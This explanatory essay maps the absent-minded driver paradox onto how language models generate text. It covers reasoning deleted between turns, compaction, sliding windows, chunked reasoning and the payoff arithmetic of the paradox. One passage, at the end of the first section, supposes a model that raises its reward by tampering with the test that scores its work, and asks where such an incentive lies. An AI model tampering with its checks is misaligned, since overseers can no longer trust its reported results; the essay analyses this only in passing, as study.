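# Imperfect recall and the absent-minded driver as a model of token-by-token generation

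## Text generation as a series of choices, and the absent-minded driver

In game theory, a decision problem has imperfect recall when the decision-maker at some point cannot reconstruct everything it earlier saw and did. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the best-known case, the absent-minded driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). The driver needs to leave a highway at the second exit but, on reaching an exit, cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. Any rule the driver adopts therefore applies at both.

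Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble the driver in one respect, because they write text in small steps, often thousands, and use the same fixed set of numbers at every step. Game theorists have argued since the 1990s about how a decision-maker like the driver should plan, what it should believe about its position, and whether it has reason to keep to the plan after setting out. How much of that argument applies to text generation depends on what happens at each step and on what the driver has forgotten.

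### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common words are a single token, and rarer words are split into several. The model's vocabulary, the full set of tokens it can produce, has tens of thousands of entries.

At each step the model receives its context, which consists of the user's request and whatever the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Nearly all the probability falls on one token after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many after "The story begins with". A separate procedure then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line of length one. Each token covers a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and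 the dart is equally likely to land anywhere. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45, more than half of all darts miss it. A developer can instead have the procedure always choose the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. The new token is added to the end of the context, and the process repeats until it produces a special end-of-text token or the response reaches a length limit.

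The darts are independent of one another. One step affects the next only through the text, because a token, once drawn, becomes part of the input to the steps that follow. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a complete response:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

So a procedure that only picks the next token still assigns a probability to every finished text. Aboulalaâ points out that drawing one token at a time samples from exactly that distribution.

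A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn a context into probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model writes. Designers typically use the same weights at every position in a text, rather than training a separate set for each. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains why. A context can hold ten thousand tokens or more, so separate weights would mean storing ten thousand sets, with far too little data to fit them all. Sharing one set avoids this problem. It also suits language, because people express similar ideas in sentences of different lengths, and what a model has learned about a phrase near the start of a text should help with the same phrase later.

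In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each input. A language model's policy is the whole mapping from contexts to token probabilities, and its weights determine that mapping.

Most of a model's training adjusts its weights to predict existing text well. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes a complete response, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score might come from a second model trained on human preferences, a test that checks whether code runs correctly, a program that verifies a mathematical answer, or a simple rule.

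Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the reward as R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the complete response. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's own responses. Han and Hu also restate this goal token by token, so that every token earns zero except the final end-of-text token, which earns the whole of R(x, y). Suppose a model writes a 500-token solution and goes wrong at token 40. The low score arrives only at token 500 and doesn't show where the mistake occurred. Working out which tokens deserve the credit or blame remains an open research problem, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

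### Decision trees and information sets

Game theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. The process starts at the root, each branch is an action, and every path ends at a leaf with a payoff. At some branching points, chance rather than the decision-maker selects the branch. Text generation can be drawn the same way, with each point a partial text, each branch an added token, and each leaf a finished response with its reward. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (2024) models a conversation this way, with the user and the model taking turns to add tokens. For ease of discussion, it assumes that both can see everything written so far.

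Imperfect recall relaxes that assumption. An information set is a group of decision points that the decision-maker cannot tell apart. The decision-maker knows which information set it has reached but not which point within the set, although it may form beliefs about that. The available actions must be the same at every point in the set, since otherwise the decision-maker could use them to tell the points apart. The policy must also be the same throughout the set, because the decision-maker cannot plan to act differently at points that look identical when it reaches them.

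An information set can contain several points even when the player has forgotten nothing. In one game, someone tosses a coin under a cup and asks a player to call it. The tree has a heads point and a tails point, both in one information set because the player never saw the coin. In a second game, the player sees the coin, decides whether to play on, and later has to name the side that came up, but has forgotten it by then. The heads and tails points are again in one information set, but this time the player once had the information and lost it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes both games as cases of imperfect information, but only the second as a case of imperfect recall.

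Piccione and Rubinstein give an exact test for perfect recall. A decision-maker's experience at a decision point is the sequence of information sets it has passed through and the actions it has taken to get there. The problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. The game with the cup passes this test because, whether the coin shows heads or tails, the player is making a first decision and has not yet acted. The game with the lost memory fails because the player cannot tell apart two points with different experiences, "saw heads, played on" and "saw tails, played on".

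A decision-maker may also forget something about its own conduct, and it matters a good deal what it forgets. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use two coin games to show the difference. In one, a player, Bob, has to submit heads or tails in advance and confirm the move on the day of the game, and he loses if the two disagree. By then he has forgotten which he submitted, but he knows that he made a choice and that he is now at the second stage. Fox and colleagues call this forgetfulness.

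In the other game, a penny starts heads up and Bob decides whether to turn it over. If he leaves it alone, he later sees heads, cannot remember whether he has already had his move, and decides again. This is called absentmindedness, which means that a single path through the game tree passes through the same information set more than once. Absentmindedness always breaks perfect recall, because the player's experience at the second visit includes the first visit and so must be longer. But a player can have imperfect recall without being absentminded, as forgetful Bob does, since he always knows which stage he has reached.

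Fox and colleagues draw the two games as diagrams in which every decision has an arrow coming in from the rule that governs it. Forgetful Bob has one rule per stage and can set them separately. Absent-minded Bob has a single rule with two arrows leading out of it, each standing for an independent random draw from that rule. The second diagram resembles a language model, which uses one set of weights and makes a new random draw for every token. But Bob's two decisions share a rule because they look the same to him, whereas a model's context ordinarily gets longer with every token it writes.

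### The driver's problem

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the highway and turn off at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. He knows that he is absent-minded and that, when he reaches an exit, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember how many he has passed. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out any external aid, such as a notebook for keeping count.

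Both intersections belong to one information set, so the driver's only decision in the bar is the continue probability p, the chance that he drives on at an intersection. If he does not randomise, his best plan is always to drive on, which is worth 1. His only other plan is always to exit, which is worth 0. Neither plan gets him home, because getting home takes a different action at each intersection.

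With a randomising device he can do better. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p), since he must drive on once and then exit. He ends up at the motel with probability p². The expected payoff of the plan, judged from the bar, is therefore

V(p) = 0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin at each intersection gives V(1/2) = 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the motel. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* finds the best p step by step using the derivative, 4 − 6p, which equals zero at p = 2/3. This is a maximum because the curve opens downwards. The driver should therefore go on with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, a plan worth V(2/3) = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Rewriting the formula as V(p) = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)² gives the same result without calculus.

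| Plan | p | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Best plan | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Always drive on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Piccione and Rubinstein give the expected payoffs but not the probability of each outcome, which can be calculated from their numbers. The best plan gets the driver home less often than the fair coin does, 2/9 of the time against 1/4, but it has a higher expected payoff because it sends him into the disastrous area less often. All of these plans fall well short of the payoff of 4 that a driver with a working memory would get every time.

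The formula contains p² because the driver can't tell the two intersections apart, so the same probability of continuing applies at both. The expected payoff is therefore a curve in p, and an intermediate probability can do better than always exiting or always continuing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this to any decision tree of this kind. The expected payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any one path, which is two for the driver.

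The driver does all of this reasoning in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because a driver who reconsiders at an intersection can arrive at a different answer. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the considerations at the intersection differ from those in the bar, but deny that there is any inconsistency.

### What imperfect recall might stand for

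The tree shows which points the driver cannot tell apart, but not why. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss three interpretations. The usual one is loss of memory: the driver has passed an intersection and doesn't remember it. But a driver could also picture every intersection on the road perfectly and still be unable to work out that the one ahead is the seventeenth. This is a failure of inference, which Piccione and Rubinstein connect with the study of bounded rationality, that is, of decision-makers with limited powers of reasoning. The distinction matters for a language model, which may have a record of its earlier steps in its context and still make poor use of it.

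Their remaining interpretation, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Isbell, replaces the forgetful individual with an organisation. Its many agents have the same interests and act on different occasions. Each agent receives instructions, and the collection of instructions is the strategy. The agents may all have good memories, but recall is imperfect because the organisation has to keep its instructions simple or because the agents have trouble communicating. The driver's problem then becomes one of, say, two attendants posted at the two exits. Both are instructed to wave the car on with probability 2/3, and neither knows which exit they are at.

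A model with shared weights looks a lot like this. The weights correspond to the card, each computation of a next token to an agent reading it, and the reward for the whole response to the agents' common interest. The reason for using a single card is also similar, since Baptista and colleagues attribute weight sharing largely to the resources needed to keep a separate set for each position. The comparison doesn't depend on whether a language model has a memory or a mind that could fail as a driver's does.

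The comparison is weaker on communication. Isbell's agents may be unable to tell one another what has happened, but within a single response, each token's computation receives the text that the previous ones produced. Two agents with the same card but different messages can behave quite differently, and then they are not in the driver's position. The lack of communication is more convincing between separate runs. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that users may deploy many copies of one program in different places, and that it can still be useful to treat all the copies as one agent with imperfect recall, even though they will not all have access to the same information.

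Isbell assumes that his agents have the same interests. In a language model, a training algorithm has adjusted one set of weights to raise an average score, but we cannot tell from the organisational picture whether that gives any single computation an interest in the score.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver's reasoning should depend on more than the tree. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their commentators, they sorted the rival solutions by two things the tree leaves out: whether there is a planning stage before the journey, and whether a decision-maker can control at one moment how it will behave later. Neither matters under perfect recall. For a language model, training looks like a natural candidate for the planning stage, since it fixes the weights before the response begins. It is harder to say what a single token controls, because the token cannot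 change the weights but does become part of the context for later tokens.

The absent-minded driver may not be the right model for text generation. That depends first on whether a language model ever meets the same context twice in one run, as the driver meets the same intersection. Where it does, we also need to know whether the policy that is best for the whole run gives the best choice at each token and, if not, which of the two training favours. The answer affects what it means for a model to have an incentive. Suppose a model could raise its reward by tampering with the test that scores its work. The tampering happens at particular tokens, the reward comes at the end of the episode (the complete run that earns it), and the same weights produce both the tampering and the rest of the response. The incentive could belong to the choices at those tokens, to the episode as a whole, or to the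 weights.

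## When a language model forgets, and when it does not

In ordinary text generation, a language model never has the same context twice in one run, because every token it writes stays in the context. The absent-minded driver therefore does not describe this case. But developers often remove text from the context to save money or make room, and some ways of removing it put the model in much the same position as the driver.

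### Full context gives perfect recall

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) treats the context at each step as the state of the process. If the first state is the prompt "Is 91 prime?", later states might be "Is 91 prime? No" and then "Is 91 prime? No, because".

The model chooses each token using only its input, so two decision points belong to the same information set exactly when the model receives the same input at both. Different prefixes are different inputs, so each prefix (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far) has its own information set.

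A prefix also contains the model's whole past. Removing its last token leaves the previous information set, and the removed token is the action the model took there. Repeating this until only the prompt is left recovers the full sequence of information sets and actions, which Piccione and Rubinstein call the experience. Any two decision points with the same prefix have the same experience, so the process meets their condition for perfect recall.

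A model is absentminded only if one run can pass through the same information set twice. If the prompt has N tokens, the context has N + t − 1 tokens at choice t, so a later context is always longer than an earlier one and can't be the same. This is true even when a model keeps writing the same sentence, because each repetition makes the context longer.

A model can have perfect recall without knowing everything. If a developer keeps the tests for a coding task secret, the model hasn't forgotten them, because it never saw them. Likewise, the player with the coin under the cup hasn't forgotten which side came up.

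There is a small exception, because developers sometimes write the opening words of a reply themselves and let the model continue. If nothing in the context shows who wrote "No, because", the model receives the same input whether it generated those tokens or a developer supplied them. The two points share an information set despite following different experiences, which is strictly a case of imperfect recall. It isn't absentmindedness, because the context gets longer with each token, so no single run reaches the same information set twice.

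A player who always knows how many moves have gone by can't be absentminded either. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, call a game timeable if all the points in any information set lie at the same depth in the tree. Two points on one path lie at different depths, so they can't share an information set. Text generation with full context is timeable as long as the context marks where the prompt ends, since the number of tokens after the mark is the number of choices made so far. A model that miscounts those tokens has made an error of inference, because the information it needs is in the context.

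Knowing the time is a much weaker condition than perfect recall, because a player could have a clock but no memory. Forgetful Bob, in the earlier coin game, is nearly such a player, and his game is timeable.

A language model's information sets therefore depend on its inputs. Using the same weights at every step doesn't by itself put those steps in one information set, because the weights define a function that can give different outputs for different inputs. The absent-minded driver can't follow the rule "go on at the first exit, turn off at the second", because he can't tell which exit he is at. A model can follow a rule like that whenever its contexts differ, within the limits of what its network can express.

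### Reasoning deleted between turns

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) draws on earlier work to split perfect recall into independent requirements: the player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can tell its past from its present and future. An absentminded player fails the last requirement. A language model is absentminded if the same input can occur twice in one run, where a run is a single path to a single payoff. A thousand users sending the same question don't make the model absentminded if each answer gets its own score.

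Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and whether that reasoning is available on the next turn of the conversation depends on the model. With o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, the system discards the reasoning after each turn and carries forward only the inputs and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic used to do the same, but according to its developer documentation page *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher keep their reasoning between turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models do not. OpenAI now also has a setting, described in its *Conversation state*, that puts the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the input of models that support it.

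Suppose a user asks a model which of two software libraries, A or B, to choose. The model rejects A in its reasoning because of the licence, but visibly answers only "Use B". The user then asks what was wrong with A. If the system has deleted the reasoning, the context still contains the recommendation but not the reason for it. The model may well name the licence again, since the same weights are processing the same question. But it may instead name slow performance, which fits the visible text equally well but played no part in the choice.

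Deleted reasoning is hard to recover because random draws helped to produce it. With the full context, the model could in principle repeat its calculations at earlier positions, since they depend only on the weights and the earlier tokens. Deleting the reasoning tokens removes the results of the random draws, so a second attempt from the same prompt may reach the same answer by a different route.

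In the game tree, two runs with different reasoning but the same visible answer reach the same information set when the next turn begins. Their experiences differ, so recall is imperfect, and the model has forgotten something it did. The context may also get shorter between turns, so length alone no longer rules out absentmindedness. But as long as the system keeps the visible conversation, every turn adds a new user message, so no earlier input can recur.

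A model's context may include reasoning that the user never saw. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the user receives either a summary of the reasoning or an empty block, along with an encrypted copy of the full text. The user's program sends that copy back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to rebuild the model's input.

A model's earlier reasoning can also drop out of its context without any visible change to the answers. On some of its newer models, Anthropic now checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same preceding messages, tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that a mismatch produces an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected blocks, in which case the model responds without them. On several models, the system also drops reasoning from an unconnected customer account, and the request goes through without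 an error. An ordinary transcript is therefore not enough to tell what was in the model's context.

### Cleared results and summaries

An agent is a model that works through a long task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and the tools' output can fill its context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest results and replaces them with placeholder text, so the model can tell that something was removed. By default, the model's own requests to the tools remain. The model therefore still has a record of what it did, even though it has lost some of what it learned.

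Schlegel and Sun's formal model includes a similar pill, which lets a player forget chosen information but still remember having taken the pill. They see uses for this in trade between AI agents, where a buyer could inspect a secret before paying and reliably forget it if the sale falls through. The placeholder corresponds to the memory of taking the pill. It also keeps the sequence of tool calls visible, so the input after the tenth call still differs from the input after the third.

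How hard it is to find the best plan depends on what the player forgets. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) single out problems in which every loss of information can be traced to the player forgetting one of its own actions. For a single decision-maker, an algorithm can find the best plan for such a problem in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the tree. For imperfect recall in general, the task is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, and no efficient method is known. Deleted reasoning fits the easier class if no tool result arrived in the middle of it, but a cleared tool result generally does not, because the lost information came from outside the model.

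Developers can also replace the old part of the context with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes the summary itself, and the developer may keep the most recent turns word for word. The testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a similar feature. Under its standard instructions, the model should summarize the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, which can include both its actions and its observations.

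Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a small model to do mathematics in rounds. In each round, the model receives an instruction, the problem and a short summary of the work so far, which is empty at the start. It writes new reasoning and then a new summary, and the system discards the reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 16,000 to 512,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 40% to about 70%, although training had used only the smaller budget.

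In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model keeps the content of its earlier attempt but loses track of who made it. A summary reports a candidate answer from the previous round. The model begins the next round by checking that answer and writes "They proposed", as if the answer were somebody else's.

The same input can occur twice in this system because the formulas Wu and colleagues give for each round contain no round number. If two rounds end with the same summary, the rounds that follow them start from identical inputs. An exact match is unlikely when the summary is a paragraph or two of free text, but more likely when it is short or follows a fixed form. A round that makes no progress may well leave the summary unchanged. A line such as "three attempts so far" in the summary would prevent the repetition if the model keeps the number up to date.

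### Sliding windows

With a sliding window, the model receives only the most recent W tokens, and older text drops out as new text comes in. Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions that chat interfaces can work this way, on a "first in, first out" basis. For developers who call them directly, Anthropic's models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 have returned an error when the text is too long, instead of silently cutting it.

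Suppose the window holds four tokens and the model has written "left right left right left right". The window after the fourth token and the window after the sixth are both "left right left right". One run has reached the same input twice, which is absentmindedness in the full sense. If the procedure always picks the most likely token, the model must repeat its earlier choice, and it will keep writing "left right" until something outside the model stops it. If the procedure draws tokens at random, the model gets another chance to leave the loop on each pass, much as the driver gets another chance to exit.

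Real windows hold thousands of tokens, so an exact repeat needs that much repeated text. Some networks apply the window separately in each layer, which lets information from older tokens travel forward through the layers. For those networks, matching the last W tokens isn't enough to make the two situations identical.

A window keeps what is recent, whether or not it is useful. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a different setting, where a learner sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. The paper measures the share of the language that the learner's output is guaranteed to cover. With five candidate languages, the share is 1/6 for a learner with no memory of past examples. A sliding window of any length leaves it at 1/6, because useless examples can fill the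 window. If the learner can choose one example to keep, the share rises to 1/3, and with two it rises to 1/2. This is some reason to prefer a good summary to a long window, though the result concerns learning from examples and does not directly show how often an agent's summaries are good.

### Models with a fixed-size state

Recurrent and state-space models, such as Mamba, carry a state of fixed size and update it with each new token instead of rereading the text. If two different texts lead to the same state, the model can't tell them apart, so they share an information set. Adding the same tokens to both texts will again lead to the same state, so the model can't tell the longer texts apart either.

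If a model has no separate clock, a state with K possible values must repeat in any run longer than K steps. This hardly matters in practice, because a 64-bit state already has more than 10¹⁹ possible values and real models have far larger states. Tracking position also takes little memory, since a counter for a million tokens needs only 20 bits. A state can repeat in a shorter run, but the more serious loss usually occurs when different texts lead to the same state.

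In *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) find that generating T tokens can require a state of order log(T/ε) bits, where ε is the error allowed over the whole continuation.

One of their examples is an alarm with two hidden regimes. The alarm sounds 10% of the time in one regime and 90% in the other, and the regime has a 1 in 5 chance of switching at each step. To continue the record of alarms, a program must keep an estimate of the current regime. It uses the estimate to draw the next output, then uses that output to update the estimate. A finite state can hold only rounded estimates, so each draw comes from a slightly wrong distribution.

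The lower bound comes from adding up these errors. A program with K states can use at most K different next-symbol distributions at any one time. Let D(K) be the average squared distance between the true distribution and the nearest of the K, with the K chosen as well as possible. Over T steps,

total error ≥ 2T × D(K).

Feng and Meng measure the total error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The total stays below ε only if D(K) is at most ε/2T. For the sources they study, K must then grow at least as fast as some power of T/ε, so the number of bits, log₂ K, grows like log(T/ε).

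The extra log T bits are needed for more accurate estimates, because small errors have more time to add up in a longer text. The lower bound holds even if the program is given a position counter whose bits aren't counted, so the log T term doesn't come from keeping track of position.

The result assumes that the starting state and the visible output together fix the state at every later step, and that the error limit applies to the whole continuation. If each token has its own error limit instead, the required memory no longer depends on T. Feng and Meng prove that log(T/ε) is the right order for sources like the alarm, with two distinct hidden regimes and nonzero probabilities throughout. For language models, they prove a general lower bound on the error, which implies the same logarithmic growth only if the next-token distributions to be imitated are varied enough.

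Private randomness also removes the dependence on T. The program can use its estimate once to draw a regime at random, then keep that regime hidden and simulate its changes from then on. It no longer has to update the estimate, so the estimate's error enters only once. For the alarm, with ε = 0.1, Feng and Meng's ordinary construction uses 9 bits for 100 steps and 12 bits for 10,000, while the version with a private regime needs 5 bits for any length. Ordinary token sampling doesn't count as private randomness, because each draw appears in the text. Reasoning tokens that the reader never sees could serve as the hidden regime if the system keeps them in the context.

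Their paper also shows that a summary can be good enough to answer a question now and still lack the information needed for the next update. The number of ones among the last 512 bits fits in 10 bits, but keeping that count exact as new bits arrive takes 512 bits in the worst case, because each update must subtract the bit leaving the window.

### Reasoning in chunks

Aghajohari and colleagues designed Delethink to avoid the growing amount of compute that long contexts require. In their main experiment, the model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens, and then the system resets the context. It keeps the question, the last 4,000 tokens and, in practice, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan. The model then continues for up to 4,000 tokens before the next reset. With five chunks, it can reason for up to 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens.

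On mathematics problems, a small model trained this way matched or beat one trained with the full 24,000 tokens in view, so much of the old text was evidently dispensable. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 96,000 reasoning tokens would take 7 months on a single H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the usual method. The model did less well with 2,000-token chunks. Larger models without special training ran into the method's limits on crosswords, because a solver has to keep every word it has already found.

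The model could receive the same input twice only if the text it carries over were the same at two resets. With 4,000 tokens carried over, that would take a very long loop. But a model can lack information about its position even if no input repeats exactly. When Aghajohari and colleagues applied the resets to a model with no special training, it kept improving for longer with 4,000-token chunks than with 8,000-token ones. They suggest that the model had no information about the resets, so it behaved as if it had plenty of room left and produced the end-of-text token less often. This is a hypothesis, but it fits how one would expect a decision-maker to behave if it could not track its position.

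A later paper, *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), studies models that fill in a block of text by repeated refinement instead of writing from left to right. At each chunk boundary, the system clears the earlier chunks but keeps the problem in view. Most versions pass a small state to the next chunk, either as text or as special learned tokens, and the rest carry nothing over. With the learned tokens, clearing the earlier chunks lowered one set of scores from 63.2 to 48.9 and another from 21.6 to 20.4.

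The comparison also included a model that passed no state from one chunk to the next. As described, each chunk starts from the problem alone, so researchers have built a system in which the same input recurs within a run. Among the methods working under the same limits, it still scored highest on every mathematics test, though it did worse than the learned tokens on code. It was trained on complete solutions rather than chunks, which may explain the result.

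### The two-call example

A simple program around a language model can reproduce the driver's problem. The program sends the model a fixed input and asks it to answer STOP or CONTINUE. STOP ends the run. After the first CONTINUE, the program wipes the context and sends exactly the same input again. A second CONTINUE also ends the run. The run scores 0 if the model answers STOP on the first call, 4 if it answers STOP on the second, and 1 if it answers CONTINUE on both.

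The model is in the absent-minded driver's position only if the reset between calls is complete. A file it can read, a time stamp or a request number would let it distinguish the two calls, just as a notebook, which Piccione and Rubinstein rule out, would let the driver distinguish the two intersections. Without such an aid, both calls belong to one information set, and the model answers CONTINUE with the same probability p each time. The expected payoff is then the same as the driver's, 4p − 3p², which is at most 4/3.

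Now let the program add one line to the input, "This is call 1" or "This is call 2". The calls are now in separate information sets, and the same weights can give a different probability of CONTINUE at each, p₁ and p₂. The expected payoff becomes

4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂ = p₁(4 − 3p₂).

This is highest when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. The model then always continues on the first call and stops on the second, for a payoff of 4. One bit of information about position has tripled the best attainable expected payoff, with the same payoffs and shared weights. But the model has to use the line to benefit from it. If training has left it with p₁ = p₂, its expected payoff is at most 4/3.

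Making the two inputs different isn't enough. Suppose the program adds a random serial number to each call, drawn independently from a very large range. The inputs will almost never match, so absentmindedness almost disappears, but the number carries no information about position. If the model continues on a fraction q of the numbers, the expected payoff is q(4 − 3q), which again can't exceed 4/3.

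Labels help if they are certain to differ, even if they don't reveal the order. Suppose the program marks one call A and the other B, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. A model that continues on A and stops on B earns 4 when A comes first and 0 when B does, for an average of 2. The table gives the best value in each case, calculated from Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs rather than measured on a real model.

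| Added to the input | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Independent random number | Continue on two-thirds of the numbers | 4/3 |
| A and B in random order | Continue on A, stop on B | 2 |
| Call number | Continue on call 1, stop on call 2 | 4 |

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 already receive a notice after each tool call with the number of tokens used and the number remaining. In the two-call example, such a notice would let the model tell the calls apart if it counted tokens over the whole run. If it counted only the tokens in the current context, the count would start again from the same figure after the reset, and the model's expected payoff would again be 4/3.

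## What a choice at one step can control

When a model in the two-call example gets identical inputs at both calls, its best policy is to answer CONTINUE with probability 2/3. This is also the best plan the absent-minded driver can make in the bar. When he reaches an intersection and recalculates, he may get a different answer, depending on what he thinks he can change from there.

### The paradox without randomising

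If the driver can't randomise, the best plan he can make in the bar is always to drive on. When he comes to an intersection, he can't tell which one it is. His plan takes him through both, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting yields 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, an average of 2. Driving on yields 1, so he should exit.

The driver's preferences haven't changed, and he has no new information, because he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles that both look sound. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't check it again unless their information or preferences change. The second is that a person should always take the action with the highest expected payoff, given what they believe at the time.

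Changing the plan to "exit" doesn't help. A driver who always exits never reaches the second intersection, so when he reaches an intersection, he can infer that it is the first. Exiting there gives a payoff of 0, so he should drive on, and he again has a reason to abandon his plan.

### The paradox with randomising

Now let the driver randomise, and let α be his credence that he is at the first intersection. Suppose he can choose a new continue probability p for this visit and any later one. At the first intersection the whole trip is still ahead, so p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. At the second he gets home with probability 1 − p and ends up at the motel with probability p, which is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

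α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

and the best choice is p = (7α − 3)/6α, or zero if that is negative. This agrees with the plan of 2/3 only when α = 1, so the driver would have to be certain that he hasn't yet passed an exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein find that certainty unreasonable. They give him frequency beliefs, so his credence in each intersection is proportional to how often he visits it. If he planned to continue with probability q, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction q of trips, so α = 1/(1 + q). With q = 2/3, α is 3/5. Under the formula, his best choice is then to continue with probability 1/3 instead of the planned 2/3, which raises his expected payoff at the intersection from 8/5 to 9/5. Other ways of assigning beliefs change the numbers but still leave a conflict with his plan.

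But 1/3 isn't stable either. Putting α = 1/(1 + q) into the formula gives

p = 2/3 − q/2.

A driver who arrives with a rule of 1/3 would rather use 1/2, and one who arrives with 1/2 would rather use 5/12. The process settles where the new choice equals the old one, p = 2/3 − p/2, which gives p = 4/9. A driver with this rule never wants to change it for the rest of the trip, and Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only time-consistent strategy. Judged from the bar, it is worth

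V(4/9) = 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19,

compared with 4/3 for the original plan. Even a fair coin does better.

The driver loses money because he treats his chance of being at each intersection as fixed while he chooses p. If his plan is p = 2/3, he has a 2/5 chance of already being at the second intersection, which favors a lower p. But if he used that lower p at every intersection, he would reach the second one less often.

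Two slips in the sources conflict with these figures. Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 reply once gives 5/9 as the time-consistent strategy's probability of continuing, although elsewhere it correctly gives 5/9 as the probability of exiting. The original paper once gives the best plan's probability of exiting as 2/3, but the correct value is 1/3.

### Deciding for this visit only

Aumann and colleagues deny that the driver can make the choice that leads to 4/9. As Piccione and Rubinstein quote them, a driver at one intersection determines his action only there, because he isn't at the other. He also knows that any reasoning that persuades him here will persuade him there. He can coordinate his actions at the two intersections only in the bar. At an intersection he should therefore take his behaviour at the other one as given, and ask whether changing his action on this visit alone (a one-off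 deviation) would raise his expected payoff. If no such deviation would, his policy is action-optimal.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original paper, crediting discussions with Aumann and with Roger Myerson, another game theorist. They call it the modified multiself approach, because the driver at each visit counts as a separate self who expects his "twin-self" to keep to the plan. They check the plan of 2/3 as follows. The driver's credence in the first intersection is 3/5. Exiting pays nothing there and 4 at the second, so it is worth

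3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he drives on from the first intersection, his twin-self exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Neither action is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The agreement doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. If the driver continues with probability q at other visits, the expected payoff from driving on now exceeds that from exiting now by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The numerator is the slope at q of V, the curve he maximised in the bar. Raising p slightly in the bar changes his behaviour at both intersections, and the slope is the sum of the two effects, each calculated with the other intersection held fixed. Under frequency beliefs, the two effects have the same relative weights as in the slope. At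 the top of the curve the slope is zero, so he gains nothing from a one-off deviation. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best policy passes the test in any decision problem of this kind. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry likewise describe the agreement between planning and action as a general phenomenon.

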